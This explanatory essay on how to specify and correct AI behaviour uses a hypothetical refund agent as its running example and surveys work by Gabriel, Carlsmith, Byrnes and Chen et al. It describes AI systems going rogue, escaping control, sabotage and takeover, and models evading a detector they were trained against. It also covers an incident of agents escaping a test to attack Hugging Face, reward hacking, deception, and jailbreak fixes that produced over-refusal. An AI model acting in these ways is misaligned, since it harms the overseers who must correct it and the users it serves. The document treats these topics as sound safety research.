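People who can't agree on what an AI system should do might still agree on how to decide. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that AI systems should be aligned with whatever principles come out of a fair process. They find two common alternatives, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", incomplete because neither gives enough guidance when several parties are involved. They also think both have the wrong kind of justification, because an AI system's behaviour has to be justifiable to the people it affects, who have different beliefs about value.

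This explains what is wrong with letting the retailer's finance director pick the rule alone. Even if she picked the best one, customers and other staff could complain that they had no say. It also avoids having to prove that one moral theory is correct. Gabriel had already argued in 2020 that the task was to find principles that people could accept despite their different moral beliefs.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three current methods: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on a written constitution. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods sufficiently justifies an AI system's controversial outputs or makes them politically legitimate. A large, well-paid group of raters could improve the data without having any authority to decide for everyone else.

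Großmann accepts that a fair process is a more plausible target than a single correct set of values, but he objects that this "moves the problem" to defining a fair process. In the retailer's vote, for example, the finance staff would win if the strict rule faced the winner of a vote between the other two, while the advisers would win under a points system. Each group could sincerely call its preferred method fair. They could vote on the voting method, but they would need a method for that vote too.

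Großmann is right that moving the problem doesn't make it disappear, but it can make it easier. People who disagree bitterly about taxes often accept the same elections and courts, partly because they expect to win sometimes. The shop staff might accept a points system for all future policies even if they would lose this time. Agreement on a procedure is less likely when one group expects to lose every vote, or when the people affected don't share an institution such as a parliament, as is the case for customers of a global AI company.

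### When the system changes what people want

The result of even a fair vote can become outdated. Views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have changed a good deal within a few decades, and a system that follows the old views may no longer do what people want. Großmann adds that AI systems may cause some of these changes themselves, which he calls *performative target shift*. In his example, people who interact with AI a lot may gradually become more accepting of AI systems acting on their own. Their approval would then partly result from the systems they were judging.

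Suppose 60% of customers call the strict rule unfair when the refund agent starts applying it, but only 35% do three years later. Customers may have noticed that prices fell and decided that the rule was worth it. Or they may have given up expecting leniency, like the people Gabriel discusses who had learned to want too little. The survey figures would be the same in both cases.

The retailer could investigate by introducing the agent in half of its regions and keeping human staff in the rest. If opinion shifted only where the agent worked, the agent was probably the cause. Interviews might suggest whether customers had been persuaded or had just become resigned. But people also change their minds for good reasons after living with a rule, so proving that the agent caused the shift wouldn't show that the new opinion was worse. The retailer would have to decide whether to go by what its customers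 want now or what they wanted before. It could ask them, but their answers would reflect three years with the agent.

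## Trial and correction in place of a full definition

The retailer may not have to settle any of this in advance. It could start the refund agent with a rough policy, reverse the decisions it dislikes, and adjust the agent until it rarely needs to reverse one. People often manage without definitions in this way. Most parents can't define good manners, but they know when a child is being rude, and after enough corrections the child usually learns.

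AI systems are much easier to correct than children. If developers can easily try a system, inspect it, change it and try it again, they may only need people who can recognise bad results. This is the strongest objection to the argument so far, because people who raise it can agree that access doesn't show what good behaviour is and still argue that this matters little.

### The correction loop

Suppose customers find the agent's emails curt. The retailer could respond like this:

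1. Copies of the agent answer 1,000 past emails, and staff read a sample of the replies.
2. The staff mark the replies they wouldn't have sent.
3. Engineers replay the marked cases, changing one thing at a time, and find that the agent is curt with customers who write in capitals.
4. Staff rewrite the curt replies, and the engineers train the agent on the new versions.
5. The engineers rerun the marked cases, along with some that the agent used to handle well and some it hasn't seen.
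6. They release the new version to a few customers, watch for complaints, and start again when they find another problem.

Access to the model makes nearly every step easier, and none of the steps requires a definition of "curt". The retailer can also keep the old weights, so it can undo a correction that makes things worse.

The loop depends on four conditions:

- Someone notices the errors.
- The people judging the results can tell good ones from bad ones.
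- The harm done before a correction is reversible, or at least small.
- A correction carries over to new cases without causing too many new faults.

The harm a fault does depends partly on how soon someone notices it. If staff notice one bad reply in 20, a fault will produce 20 bad replies on average before anyone starts to correct it. Twenty failures matter far more if the system is deleting databases than if it is writing curt emails. It also matters who bears the harm. The retailer can repay a wrongly refused customer a month later, but by then she may have missed a rent payment.

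The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on controlling the motivations of advanced AI, describes how the fourth condition could fail. He worries about a "whack-a-mole" dynamic, in which training away bad behaviour on some inputs keeps causing it on others. Suppose a system starts with 100 faults, and each correction causes r new ones on average. If r is below 1, then

total corrections = 100 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 100 ÷ (1 − r)

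The developer needs 200 corrections if r is 0.5 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, she never finishes. Carlsmith points out that enough testing should at least reveal that this is happening.

### When people can't judge the results

Some tasks are hard to define, but their results are easy to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Few people could write down exactly what makes something look like a bus, but almost anyone can recognise one, so trial and correction suits this task very well.

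On other tasks, people repeat the same mistakes of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are most concerned about deciding whether a new AI model is safe. Suppose ten papers each offer evidence that a model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one, and a reviewer who treats them as independent may become too confident.

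More rounds of correction can make this worse, because training on people's approval removes only the mistakes they can see. In many fields, later results expose mistakes that people missed. For example, physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the medium they thought carried light, after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety can't rely on this, since developers might release a dangerous system before they discover that their assessment was wrong. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems more capable than people, and accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch.

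### A smaller target than good values

People's judgement may be good enough if the standard is modest. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares two aims, using terms from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A *sovereign* AI would have such good values that people could let it shape the future without ever correcting it. A *corrigible* AI may have flawed values, but it follows instructions and doesn't *go rogue*, where going rogue roughly means seeking power against its overseers' wishes.

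Carlsmith accepts that even slightly wrong values could lead to a nearly worthless future if a very powerful system pursued them as hard as it could. A sovereign AI would therefore need almost perfect values. An instruction-following AI mainly has to reject certain actions whenever it could take them, and Carlsmith thinks this leaves much more room for error. He compares it to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes that no person would.

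He divides the work of making such an AI safe into four steps:

1. Get it to follow instructions in situations where testing is safe.
2. Make sure it isn't faking good behaviour there.
3. Make sure it will still follow instructions in dangerous situations, where it could cause a catastrophe by going rogue.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

Carlsmith expects the fourth step, writing the instructions, to be comparatively easy. Sabotage, escaping from the developer's computers and trying to take over the world are "flagrantly contrary to most reasonable instructions". Developers who have an AI that follows instructions can also use it to search those instructions for loopholes. He acknowledges that some cases are philosophically harder.

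If he is right, the most important part of a specification may fit on one page. Like the partial standards discussed earlier, that part would forbid things that almost everyone opposes. But it wouldn't determine whether an agent should apply the strict refund rule or the hardship rule, since an agent that never seeks power could apply either. Carlsmith notes that once an AI is safe, developers often have more room to fail and try again as they learn to get useful work out of it. A short list of prohibitions could therefore make it safe to settle much of the rest by trial and correction.

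Carlsmith also thinks access will help a great deal with the earlier steps. Researchers can run an AI on a vast range of safe inputs and see how each change in training affects its behaviour, which they could never do with a person. He suggests it may not be that hard to reach a point where people would trust a roughly human-level AI more than a human to turn down a chance to take over the world. But he is still very worried about the second step, partly because training a model until a detector stops raising alarms may only teach it to evade the detector.

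### When there is no second attempt

The third step is difficult because nobody can test it directly. To find out whether an AI would take over the world if it could, developers would have to give it the chance. They could try to trick it into thinking it has the chance, but a very capable AI might recognise the test.

They could also study how an AI behaves when its situation changes in safer ways. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI could do many tasks better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power, but its developers train it not to. They have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of a few other teams out of its training, then check whether it still avoids pressing the button when it meets them. If it does, it probably won't press the button with Dolphins fans either. But a real opportunity to seize power may differ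 from every safe test much more than one team's fans differ from another's.

This difference is central to Byrnes's case against relying on tests. His former colleagues could test their solar probe's sensor against heat and radiation on Earth, but it had to work the first time it entered the sun's corona. Developers can also run some safe tests on an AGI, but once such systems are spreading around the world, inventing technologies and getting chances to entrench their power, a bad decision may be permanent. He compares this to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but fails in cold rain, a problem that more laps of the track won't fix.

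Gradual progress doesn't reassure him either. If someone feared that a large nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, setting off one a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, wouldn't show that the full-sized one was safe. Carlsmith is more hopeful about small steps. He argues that each generation of AI has to be safe only in the situations it actually meets, not at every later level of ability, and can then help people make the next one safe.

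Small steps help if problems appear in a mild form before they appear in a catastrophic one. So far, AI developers have had some warnings. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could still deactivate most of them and strengthen its safeguards. But the attack began in a test that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, so developers can be wrong about which tests are safe.

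Byrnes doesn't think a longer specification would solve this. He thinks developers need to understand a system well enough to predict what it will do in conditions they can't test, and that nobody is close to doing so. He suspects that a useful specification would describe an AI's motives more than its actions, but he doesn't know what it would look like. He is less optimistic than Carlsmith about how easy the instructions will be to write.

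### Automated researchers and ten known failures

AI agents can already do much of the trial and correction themselves when tests are safe and the failures are well known. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to correct ten kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the tests penalised |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth |
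| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request disguised by a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool results |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Saying something the model knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source provided doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes |
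| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again. The agents could see each other's results, but they couldn't see the test questions or train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

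Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 60% to 90% on a test would close 75% of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives 43%, whereas the ordinary average would be 63%. If a method makes no progress on one of the tests, its combined score is zero.

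According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on another test the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The paper's claim about capabilities is more cautious than Anthropic's summary, which also says the fixes didn't degrade them. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The capability check rejected a method only when the drop clearly exceeded the statistical uncertainty, so it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

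Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

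Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't equal. The human researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it was probably partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The comparison is weak evidence that the agents had better ideas, but it suggests that even experts' first attempts often fail. The agents' best scores rose steadily as they tried more methods, and starting them from a human idea made no clear difference.

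In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. This training closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had tuned its fixes against the same kind of automated audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

### Who defined the failures

Researchers, not the agents, chose the ten failures and decided what counted as one. Chen and colleagues picked widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show, and mostly used tests that other researchers had published. For each test, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were correct and that the test measured the right behaviour. They then gave each agent a briefing that described the failure and named the tests it had to improve on.

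Some of these standards reflect long arguments between people. One of the privacy tests, for example, is based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The definition of reward hacking refers to what the user wants, and whoever wrote the test had to decide what that was.

The agents therefore automated the search for ways to make a model meet a standard. Fallible humans wrote the benchmarks, although Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". It proposes that people choose or build these, agents look for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

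The choice of tests made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one prompt injection test to improve on, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second. In similar experiments with jailbreaks, some methods scored well by making the model refuse harmless requests too. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of them. A separate check rejected these methods, but only because the researchers had already decided that a model shouldn't refuse harmless requests.

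Anthropic notes that the study didn't measure political bias. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already built an agent that reduced political bias and other failures with little human intervention. But somebody still had to decide which answers counted as biased, and people with different politics might disagree.

Agents also have nothing to optimise when a failure has no test. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test. If it worked, people would only have to recognise the failure a few times, which would support the objection. But a few examples don't settle which other cases count as the same failure. Three examples of curt emails, for instance, don't settle whether a short, polite email is also too curt. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may eventually design the measures themselves, and that a hidden flaw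 in one would affect all the research that relied on it.

### Where the loop can replace a definition

Trial and correction can replace a definition when people readily agree on what is wrong, mistakes do little harm, and corrections carry over to new cases. The refund agent's tone and the layout of a report are examples. This approach can also work where tastes differ, if each user can correct their own assistant. The objection succeeds in these cases, which may make up much of everyday AI use.

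With the hardship rule, the loop only postpones the decision. Suppose two managers take turns reviewing the agent's work. The first reverses its hardship refunds, and the engineers train the agent to refuse such requests. The second then reverses the refusals, and the engineers train it to grant the requests again. This could go on forever, even though both managers notice every case, know what they want and can undo the harm. The four conditions aren't enough if the people judging the results disagree. The managers have to agree on a rule, or the retailer has to put someone in charge.

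Postponing the decision can still be worthwhile, because the managers will then discuss real customers instead of an abstract principle. English judges developed much of contract law by ruling on one case at a time, but their rulings guided later courts, so they were gradually writing a definition. The retailer also takes a risk by waiting, since its customers may get used to whatever the agent does.

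Trial and correction doesn't work when the first serious mistake can't be undone, or when nobody can recognise the mistake. In those cases, developers have to state the standard for good behaviour beforehand and find strong evidence that the system meets it. If Carlsmith is right, the standard for preventing an AI takeover may be fairly short, and the main difficulty will be checking that the system meets it.

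Other irreversible decisions are also controversial. Suppose an AI system could stop malaria by releasing genetically modified mosquitoes that would wipe out their own species. Nobody could bring the species back, and people disagree about whether it would be right to destroy it. The system's operators could test its predictions in simulations and forbid it to seize power, but they would still have to decide whether to let it release the mosquitoes.
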